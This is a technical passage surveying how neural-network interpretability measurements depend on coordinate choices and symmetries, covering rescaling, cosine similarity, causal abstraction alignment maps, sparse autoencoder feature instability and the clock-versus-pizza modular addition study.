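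Many properties of a network stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. Suppose one neuron adds its activation times a vector w to the residual stream, and a later neuron has input weights g. The direct connection between them has strength w·g, apart from the effect of normalization. Applying a rotation R changes the entries of both vectors, but (Rw)·(Rg) = w·g, so the connection is the same. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers also holds after rotation, because it concerns whole vectors rather than their entries.

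A coordinate-free direction may still be a poor unit of analysis. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior) that steers for four different tasks when scaled to four different lengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. Rotations preserve lengths and sums, so both problems remain after any rotation of the basis.

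Freedom to choose coordinates also makes sparsity uninformative. For example, the linear map that sends (x, y) to (3x + y, x + 3y) has four connections, because each output depends on both inputs. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same map multiplies one coordinate by 4 and the other by 2, which leaves only two connections. Any matrix can be simplified this way, with one rotation of the inputs and another of the outputs that together leave at most one connection per coordinate. So if we can choose both rotations freely, we learn nothing about the network by finding such a sparse description, because every network has one. Only the multipliers, 4 and 2, are facts about the map. If we also allow stretching, the multipliers can change too, and only the number of nonzero multipliers stays fixed.

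There is good reason not to require explanations to hold under coordinate changes that the network doesn't allow. The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found would mean little if neurons could be rotated at will. The activation function rules this out, so it is an empirical finding that a couple of hundred neurons are enough.

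## Which measurements change when a network is only rescaled or rotated?

Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes many of the numbers that researchers use to describe the unit. Take a unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 12, which adds 12·ReLU(3x) to the output. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing weight gives 6·ReLU(6x), the same function. For the input x = 1, the two versions compare as follows:

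| Measurement | 12·ReLU(3x) | 6·ReLU(6x) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 36 | 36 |
| Incoming weight times outgoing weight | 36 | 36 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 153 | 72 |
| Activation | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient (slope of the output with respect to the activation) | 12 | 6 |
| Activation times gradient | 36 | 36 |
| Is the activation above 5? | no | yes |

Rescaling multiplies the activation by some number and divides the gradient by the same number, so activation times gradient stays the same. However, when this formula is applied to a network's inputs, where it is called gradient times input, adding a constant to the inputs can change the result.

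Scores computed from a unit's activation alone change when the unit is rescaled. The same unit can be above a fixed threshold in one version of the network and below it in the other, and units ranked by activation size can change order. This also affects the gated neurons of recent language models. Doubling a neuron's input weights outside the SiLU and halving its output vector doubles its activation without changing the function the network computes.

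Penalties on activation size can be avoided for the same reason. A sparse autoencoder can halve every entry of its list h and double the columns of D, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty therefore works only if something limits the length of those columns.

### Weight decay chooses a scale

Many training runs use weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For a unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, the function above fixes only the product wa = 36. Since

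w² + a² = (w − a)² + 2wa

the sum is smallest when w = a = 6, which gives 72. With weight decay, gradient descent can come to rest only at such a balanced version.

Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps changes w² and a² by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant. A unit whose weights start at 3 and 12 keeps a difference of 12² − 3² = 135 throughout training. The unit's scale therefore depends on its starting weights.

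Other penalties lead to other scales. Suppose the training input is x = 2 and the penalty is the squared activation plus the squared outgoing weight, or (2w)² + a². The version with the lowest penalty then has w ≈ 4.2 and a ≈ 8.5. So the size of an activation depends partly on the training rule, even when the function is the same.

### The dispute about flat minima

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to explain why neural networks generalize, that is, do well on inputs outside their training data. A popular explanation is that training finds flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly if the weights change a little. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target output of 36, and the loss is half the squared error. The largest curvature of the loss at the minimum is w² + a², the sum of the squares of the unit's two weights. This is 153 for the original unit, 72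 for the balanced one, and about 90,000 for a unit with weights of 300 and 0.12.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the symmetries of ReLU networks to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. These networks make the same predictions, so they generalize equally well. The paper concludes that most notions of flatness can't be used directly to explain generalization. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change later measures of flatness.

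Flatness doesn't always explain why networks generalize, even if we consider only the flattest networks that fit the data, which no rescaling can make flatter. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found settings with two-layer ReLU networks in which flatness provably implies generalization, and others in which some of the flattest networks generalize badly. In some of the latter settings, algorithms that seek flat minima still found networks that generalize, so something other than flatness must have helped.

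### Cosine similarity

Rotating two vectors or rescaling all their coordinates by the same factor doesn't change their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Rescaling coordinates by different factors can change it. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine becomes (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the next layer divides its weights for that coordinate by 3, the network's output stays the same.

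Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in trained networks by multiplying the last hidden vector by an invertible matrix D and the classifier's weights by D⁻¹, which left the predictions unchanged. In a small network for handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbors. Cain writes that 28% of the neighbors changed, but the overlap score behind this figure counts each replacement twice. In a network for photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05 on average, and the neighbors changed by a similar amount.

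A layer that ends in ReLU can rescale its units but can't output arbitrary mixtures of them. Cain's conclusion that hidden vectors are defined only up to an invertible linear map therefore goes too far for such a layer. Applying a general invertible map D means either changing the analyst's coordinates or adding a layer. Rescaling alone can still change cosines, as the tripled coordinate shows.

In some models, training leaves the scale of every coordinate completely open. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which represent each user and each item by a vector and predict a user's interest from the inner product. Tripling one coordinate of all the item vectors and dividing the same coordinate of the user vectors by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged. Whether training settles the scale depends on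 the penalty:

- If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, all rescalings are equally good. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.
- If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, much like weight decay, the solution is unique up to rotations, and so are the cosines.

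The separate penalty makes cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are then the best measure of similarity in meaning. The separate penalty may also give worse predictions on new data, since earlier experiments found that the penalty on the product predicted better. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five groups, which items appeared alike varied greatly across several reasonable rescalings of the same model.

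*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training objectives that don't constrain angles, not from cosine similarity. If training keeps all vectors at length 1, rescaling the coordinates generally breaks this constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. This is compatible with the analysis by Steck and colleagues, who also suggest training with cosine similarity as a remedy. Normalizing the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions.

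### Choosing an inner product for a language model

Let λ(x) be the context vector, a language model's final state for a context x, and let γ(y) be the readout vector for a token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If we multiply all readout vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the inverse of Aᵀ, the probabilities stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that training doesn't single out an inner product, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary angles between readout vectors to mean anything.

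They propose to choose the inner product by meaning. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary freely, like language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues ask for an inner product in which such concepts are orthogonal. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is independent of the value of the other. This leads them to

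⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the readout vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which means rescaling the vectors so that their variance is 1 in every direction. The derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 without having a principle for doing so.

This inner product doesn't depend on the coordinates. Multiplying the readout vectors by A turns C into ACAᵀ, and

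(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v

It depends on the vocabulary instead, because C gives every token equal weight, however rare.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, differences such as "queen" minus "king" aligned with the concept's average difference much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, often were not.

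*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-orthogonality should be expected by default. It reports results from rerunning the code of a follow-up study that used the same whitening. Joy and sadness came out roughly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words showed the same geometry as animal categories, and so did an untrained readout matrix. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. In real models, high dimension has a similar effect, since the cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for n = 2,048.

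This is a strong objection to orthogonality as evidence, and it shows that a measurement can be independent of the coordinates and still provide little information about the model. The objection doesn't undermine the finding about "queen" and "king", because that test used random pairs of words as its baseline.

Researchers haven't settled on one inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the one from Park and colleagues, while *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines another for activations, under which the basic units of representation are orthogonal. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues argue that no flat geometry is enough. They want two context vectors to count as close if they lead to similar probabilities, since changing coordinates can't affect those probabilities.

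A common method of steering a model is to add the weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained on the context vectors, to the context vector. The result depends on the coordinates used for the context vectors. For example, if a probe has weights (1, 1) and we triple the first coordinate of all context vectors, the probe needs weights of (1/3, 1) to give the same outputs. Adding these weights moves the context vector by (1/3, 1), which is (1/9, 1) in the old coordinates. An alternative is to add the probe's weights to the average readout vector that the context predicts, and then find the context vector that predicts this new average. This gives consistent results because readout vectors and probe weights change in the same way when the coordinates change. In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe for third-person verbs directly to the context vector also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely,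 while the alternative mainly moved probability from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains".

### Which measures survive which changes

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sorted common measurements by the changes that leave them the same. The table gives some of their results in simplified form:

| Measurement | Stretching one coordinate | Multiplying all coordinates by 3 | Rotation |
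|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent directions, CCA | same | same | same |
| Cosine, nearest neighbors, linear CKA | changes | same | same |
| Length, distance, reconstruction error | changes | changes | same |
| Sum of the coordinates' absolute values | changes | changes | changes |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare the activations of two networks on the same inputs. CCA finds combinations of units in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. For each network, linear CKA subtracts each unit's average activation and makes a table of the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then compares the two tables and gives a score of at most 1.

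Linear CKA can give less than a perfect score to two networks that differ only in the scale of individual units. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units whose activations are each 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. If we triple one unit's activations and divide its outgoing weights by three, the linear CKA between the original and rescaled layers is 0.78, while CCA still gives a perfect score.

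CCA is not necessarily the better measure, because it ignores all invertible linear maps. Yao and colleagues, citing earlier work on CKA, note that such a measure generally can't tell any two networks apart if they have at least as many units as there are test inputs. A measure can therefore ignore too many changes or too few, and which ones it should ignore depends on which changes the network allows.

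The rotations that a transformer's architecture allows in the residual stream don't change the cosines there, but the cosines between an attention head's keys can change, because the queries can compensate for a stretch of the keys, even with rotary position encodings. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens based on the cosines between their keys. With this method, two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function could discard different tokens. These cosines are therefore not properties of the function, though KeyDiff may still work well.

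Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. They reply that anyone who wants to generalize beyond those weights has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

### A component count that depends on the basis

Even a method that starts from rotation-invariant quantities can lose this invariance if one of its steps treats the coordinates separately. The procedure that Karasan tested, parallel analysis, does this when it shuffles the coordinates. Here it was part of a method for deciding whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question:

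1. Take the residual-stream vectors of the text's tokens and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.
2. Shuffle each coordinate separately across the tokens, 50 times. This keeps the values of every coordinate but destroys the relationships between coordinates.
3. Keep components, starting with the largest, as long as their variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding variance in the shuffled data.
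4. Score a given answer by how much of its vectors lies in the space of the kept components, and compare the score with a fixed threshold.

A rotation doesn't change the variances in the first step. But shuffling keeps the variance of each coordinate and makes the covariances average zero, so the standard of comparison depends on how the variance is divided among the coordinates. A rotation changes this division.

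Karasan gives an extreme case in which the vectors vary along only one direction, with variance v. If this direction is the first coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance along it at v, so the component doesn't exceed the standard and the method keeps nothing. If the data is rotated so that the direction becomes (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), the component still has variance v, but the variances of the shuffled coordinates are only 4v/9, 4v/9 and v/9. The method then keeps the component if there are at least 40 tokens. Even models with LayerNorm allow this rotation.

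A better way of shuffling can't fix this. Karasan proves that no procedure that builds its comparison data from the original data alone can do all of the following:

- keep the distribution of values in every coordinate exactly the same
- give correspondingly rotated results when the data rotate
- change the covariances

A rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis. A procedure that meets the first two conditions must therefore preserve the distribution along every direction, and these distributions together determine the whole cloud of points. The comparison data would then be the original data reordered. Random Gaussian data with the same total variance, spread equally over all directions, avoid this problem because they do not meet the first condition. The proof requires that every rotation be allowed, so it covers models with RMSNorm but not those with LayerNorm.

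The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, three sets of questions and five rotations per model, for a total of 75 comparisons of 100 texts each. In the median comparison, the rotation changed the number of components for 79% of the texts, and for 26% it changed the decision about the evidence. Reshuffling at random without a rotation changed the number of components for only 74 of 1,200 texts and changed no decisions. Using 200 shuffles instead of 50 hardly helped.

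The number of components usually changed little, with a median change of 2 compared with a median original number of 39. The changed decisions matter more, but the shuffling may not be their only cause. The full method also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before the first step, which changes the principal components in a way that depends on the basis. To isolate the effect of the shuffling, Karasan left out this division and only centered the data. The 1,141 changes in 1,200 cases mentioned in the first section come from this version, so the shuffling alone caused them.

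Karasan also tested two scores that use only lengths and inner products. One keeps the largest components until they account for 90% of the variance. The other uses all components but gives less weight to those with little variance. Rotations changed these scores by less than one ten-millionth, which is rounding error.

| Score | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 0.703 |
| Components with 90% of the variance | 0.697 |
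| All components, weighted | 0.712 |
| Probability the model gives to the answer | 0.689 |

AUROC is the probability that a text with the evidence gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The invariant scores were about as accurate as parallel analysis, so dependence on the basis had not improved accuracy. None of the methods based on activations consistently beat simply checking the probability the model assigns to the answer.

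### The same function with a different geometry

Rescaling and rotation keep the number of units the same. If the number can change, the geometry of the activations can change much more. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study this for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of known function-preserving changes affects the activations in only three ways, apart from reordering the units and undoing earlier changes:

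- **Addition** of new units whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out.
- **Duplication** of a unit, with the copies sharing its outgoing weight.
- **Scaling** of a unit's activations.

Adding or rescaling a unit can change the cosine similarity between activations without changing the network's output. In the two-bit network from the first section, f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) produce the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0. Adding the unit ReLU(x1) with an outgoing weight of zero changes the activations to (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Scaling the new unit by 10, or using a hundred unscaled copies of it, raises the cosine to 0.99. The network still outputs −1 for (1,0) and 2 for (1,1).

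Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by calculating the inner product of the network's activations for every pair of inputs, doing the same with recorded brain activity, and correlating the two sets of numbers. Theiss and colleagues ask which correlations are possible for a ReLU network that computes a given function. The range grows with the number of units until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. When there are no more test inputs than input dimensions, as is typical for images, the limits are usually −1 and +1. For ten images, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach them. If the comparison is with another ReLU network instead of a brain, the upper limit is always +1, even if that network computes a completely different function.

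These results show what is possible, not what training produces. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the version with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove the ambiguity. This choice eliminates any unit with no effect on the output, because its weights only add to the sum. Each remaining unit then counts toward the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the function. For the unit from the start of this section, the squared activation at x = 1 is 9 in the original version and 36 in the balanced version, where it equals the product of the unit's weights. Under some further conditions, the geometry is unique and does not depend on the number of units in the network.

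The geometry still depends on what is minimized. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks without activation functions on a task in which items belong to a hierarchy, like species in a family tree, but have random input codes. Minimizing the activations and outgoing weights gave a geometry that clearly showed the hierarchy. Minimizing all the weights gave one that also reflected the random input codes and showed the hierarchy only faintly. Both kinds of solution tolerated random changes to the weights better than solutions with arbitrary geometry did. Braun and colleagues suggest that this could be why brains and artificial networks often have similar geometry.

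## Can one network support several different explanations?

Two people can study the same weights in the same coordinates and still explain them differently, because each has to decide which parts of the network matter, what their activations represent, and what kind of algorithm to look for. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards for a good explanation. They define an explanation as an algorithm and a mapping that shows where in the network each step takes place.

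Researchers look for explanations of a network's behavior in two main ways. In the "where-then-what" approach, they find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then work out what its units do, as Arora and colleagues did for singular and plural verbs. In the "what-then-where" approach, they write down a plausible algorithm and then look for activations that match its intermediate steps.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

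Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. They then counted the ways to read the units in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations, and found 45,543, or 535.8 per circuit on average. An overview diagram in the paper gives a far lower count, 25 "unique abstractions". They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

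Some of this variety comes from conventions, as another XOR network in the paper shows. One of its hidden units has a low activation when the bits differ, a higher one when both are 0, and the highest when both are 1. Reading this unit as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.151 it detects equal bits, and with a cutoff of 0.397 it is an AND gate. Another unit receives two signals, one for "at least one bit is 0" and one for "both bits are 0". The second signal can't be on while the first is off, so gates that differ only in their output for that combination fit equally well.

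Even the choice between algorithms is partly a matter of naming. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four passed. Two of them are

(not both) and (at least one)

not (both or neither)

Both formulas fit the same two units. If we swap which activations count as 1 in both units, the first formula turns into the second. The other two formulas are a similar pair with a redundant step added. But the first formula also passed with a different unit in the role of "at least one", and naming doesn't explain that difference in where a step happens.

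The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the approach that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations. The problem also occurs on tasks other than XOR. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

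The circuit counts depend on how deletion is defined. Here, deleting a unit is equivalent to setting its activation to zero. Shifting a unit's activation and compensating elsewhere in the network could therefore change which circuits work, just as it changes attributions that use a zero baseline.

### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers who start from an algorithm need a way to test whether a network's activations match the algorithm's steps. Causal abstraction tests this by changing a variable in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agree.

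A standard example is a task where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes S1, whether the first pair matches, and S2, whether the second pair matches, and then compares them. If the input is two circles, a star and a moon, S1 is yes and S2 is no, so the answer is no. If we then replace S1 with its value from an input that starts with a square and a triangle, S1 becomes no and the answer changes to yes.

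We run the network on the second input and record the activations that we think carry S1. Then we run it on the first input and insert those activations. If the network's answer also changes to yes, it matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce a match, and guessing gives 50% on this task.

Trained networks seldom reserve particular units for a variable like S1. Researchers therefore apply an invertible alignment map to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse map. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that earlier work on the task with pairs found no group of units that matched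 the algorithm, but did find a match after rotating one hidden layer.

Rewriting a network exactly need not change the result of this test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact match between a network and an algorithm carries over to an invertible recoding of the network's variables. But the alignment map has to account for the recoding. If we multiply one ReLU unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the alignment map may need to undo the scaling, which no rotation can do. A test that allows only rotations can therefore give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

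### When the map does the algorithm's work

The obvious remedy is to allow more kinds of maps, but this makes the test too easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with arbitrary invertible maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, like all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
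- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps of values that come from real inputs, which is also what researchers use in practice.

The second and third conditions show how the map itself can produce the match. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute the value of any variable the algorithm might use. After a swap, the inverse map can return activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then works like a lookup table, and the match gives no information about how the network gets its answer.

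Geiger and colleagues give a milder example, in which a circuit for the task with pairs computes S1 and computes the final answer directly from the four objects, without ever computing S2. We can still recover S2, because the second pair matches exactly when S1 and the final answer are the same. So there is an invertible map from (S1, answer) to (S1, S2), and after this translation the circuit matches the algorithm that compares S1 with S2, even though the map computes S2 and the circuit does not.

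Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned from data, using invertible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task with pairs, rotations worked much less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which seems to show where the network stores S1 and S2. This pattern disappeared with the more complex maps, which were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the best maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

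Results for language models were similar. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ana". The candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. Of four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, only the two larger ones had learned the task, but nonlinear maps could match the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. In the largest model (410 million parameters), the accuracy with rotations followed the model's progress during training much more closely than the accuracy with nonlinear maps did.

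However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding it can be hard. In the task with pairs, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names did poorly on sentences with different names.

### Does it help to restrict the map?

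Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem by Sutter and colleagues to an older philosophical debate about when a physical object runs a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if this only required some mapping between the object's states and the program's, far too many objects would count as running far too many programs. Philosophers responded by requiring more than a mapping, for example that the object's parts cause changes in each other in the way the program describes. The theorem shows that even this causal requirement is not enough if the mapping can be arbitrary.

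Geiger and colleagues accept the result and agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to work out exactly how to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing S1 with S2, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. An explanation is unlikely to support such predictions if it relies on a map that doesn't reflect how the system works, and the failure on new names is an example.

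A natural response is to limit the complexity of the map, usually by requiring it to be linear. One argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily use information stored linearly. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers debated the same question about probes without resolving it.

Even linear maps can produce false matches. Suppose a language model outputs "are" if a coordinate n is positive and "is" if it is negative. Another coordinate, g, is −1 for men and +1 for women, and has no effect on the verb. "The man next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model outputs "is" for both. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and swap only (g + n)/√2, inserting the woman's value into the man's sentence gives (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The reverse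 swap gives (0, −1.5) and "is". Both results match the false rule that women take plural verbs and men take singular ones.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in real models. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map of two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map produced the false rule about gender and verbs. In Llama 3.1 8B, another map seemed to locate the step of carrying a 1 in addition. For "27 and 64", inserting the value from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81, which is what the schoolbook algorithm gives without the carry.

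The model doesn't seem to need this supposed carry variable. Removing both coordinates from the activations reduced accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The geometry also gave reason for doubt. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, whereas the two directions lined up for subject-verb number agreement.

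### Features that depend on the autoencoder

The methods above start from a particular behavior. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without one, but the list of features they produce still depends on the choice of basis, the number of features the interpreter allows, and the random initialization.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured how well the result reconstructed the activations. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features,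 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder.

Other features in the larger autoencoders mostly repackaged information that the smaller ones already had. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A smaller autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards using fewer features at a time, so it favors the nine combinations even though they contain no new information.

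To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. About four parts per feature explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

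Changing only the random seed also changes many of the features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of separately trained autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their input directions and their output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a small Pythia model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

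Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a plausible description is little evidence that another run would find the same feature. The overlap was lower for longer lists and rose with more training. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used ReLU autoencoders with fewer features.

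Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear across runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only output directions.

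Deleting the unstable features harmed the model much less than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Taken together, however, those from different seeds covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often describe a shared region in different bases. This resembles the problem with two Gaussian sources, where the data determine the plane but not the axes. But the shared region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so it constrains the individual features only loosely.

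### The clock and the pizza

The explanations so far described a single network, or its activations, in different ways. Separately trained networks can also reach the same answers by different methods, and this difference remains however we describe them. The best-known example comes from *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 study by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues of small transformers that learned modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p, for example 59.

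Both methods place the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. In the clock method, the network adds the angles, as one adds hours on a clock. This requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest for the right answer.

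In the pizza method, the network adds the two points themselves. Their sum lies on the line through the center at angle w(a + b)/2, and doubling this angle gives the same result as the clock. But if the two points are nearly opposite, their sum is close to the center and says little about the angle. The score is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For p = 59, the sums 15 + 16 and 1 + 30 both equal 31. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. With k = 1, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.999 for 15 + 16 but only 0.03 for 1 + 30. With k = 2, the pizza algorithm's score for 1 + 30 is also 0.999, so a network that uses several values of k can still add correctly.

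The two methods give the same final answers, but their scores are different functions of a, b and c, so no function-preserving reparameterization can turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by checking whether the scores depended on a − b. The method a network learned depended on the type of attention chosen before training. Ordinary attention tended to lead to the clock, while attention fixed to weight all tokens equally led to the pizza. Some networks used both methods at the same time.

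### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Researchers could compare two methods for modular addition because they had already worked out both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require working out the methods first. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

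To apply this to two networks, they first make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then measure how similar networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's hidden activations into the other's. The final score, which they call congruity, is about 0 if the first network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the second network, in which case the interpretations probably differ. The score is about 1 if the first network is closer to its own variants only half the time, in which case the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

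They first tried this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

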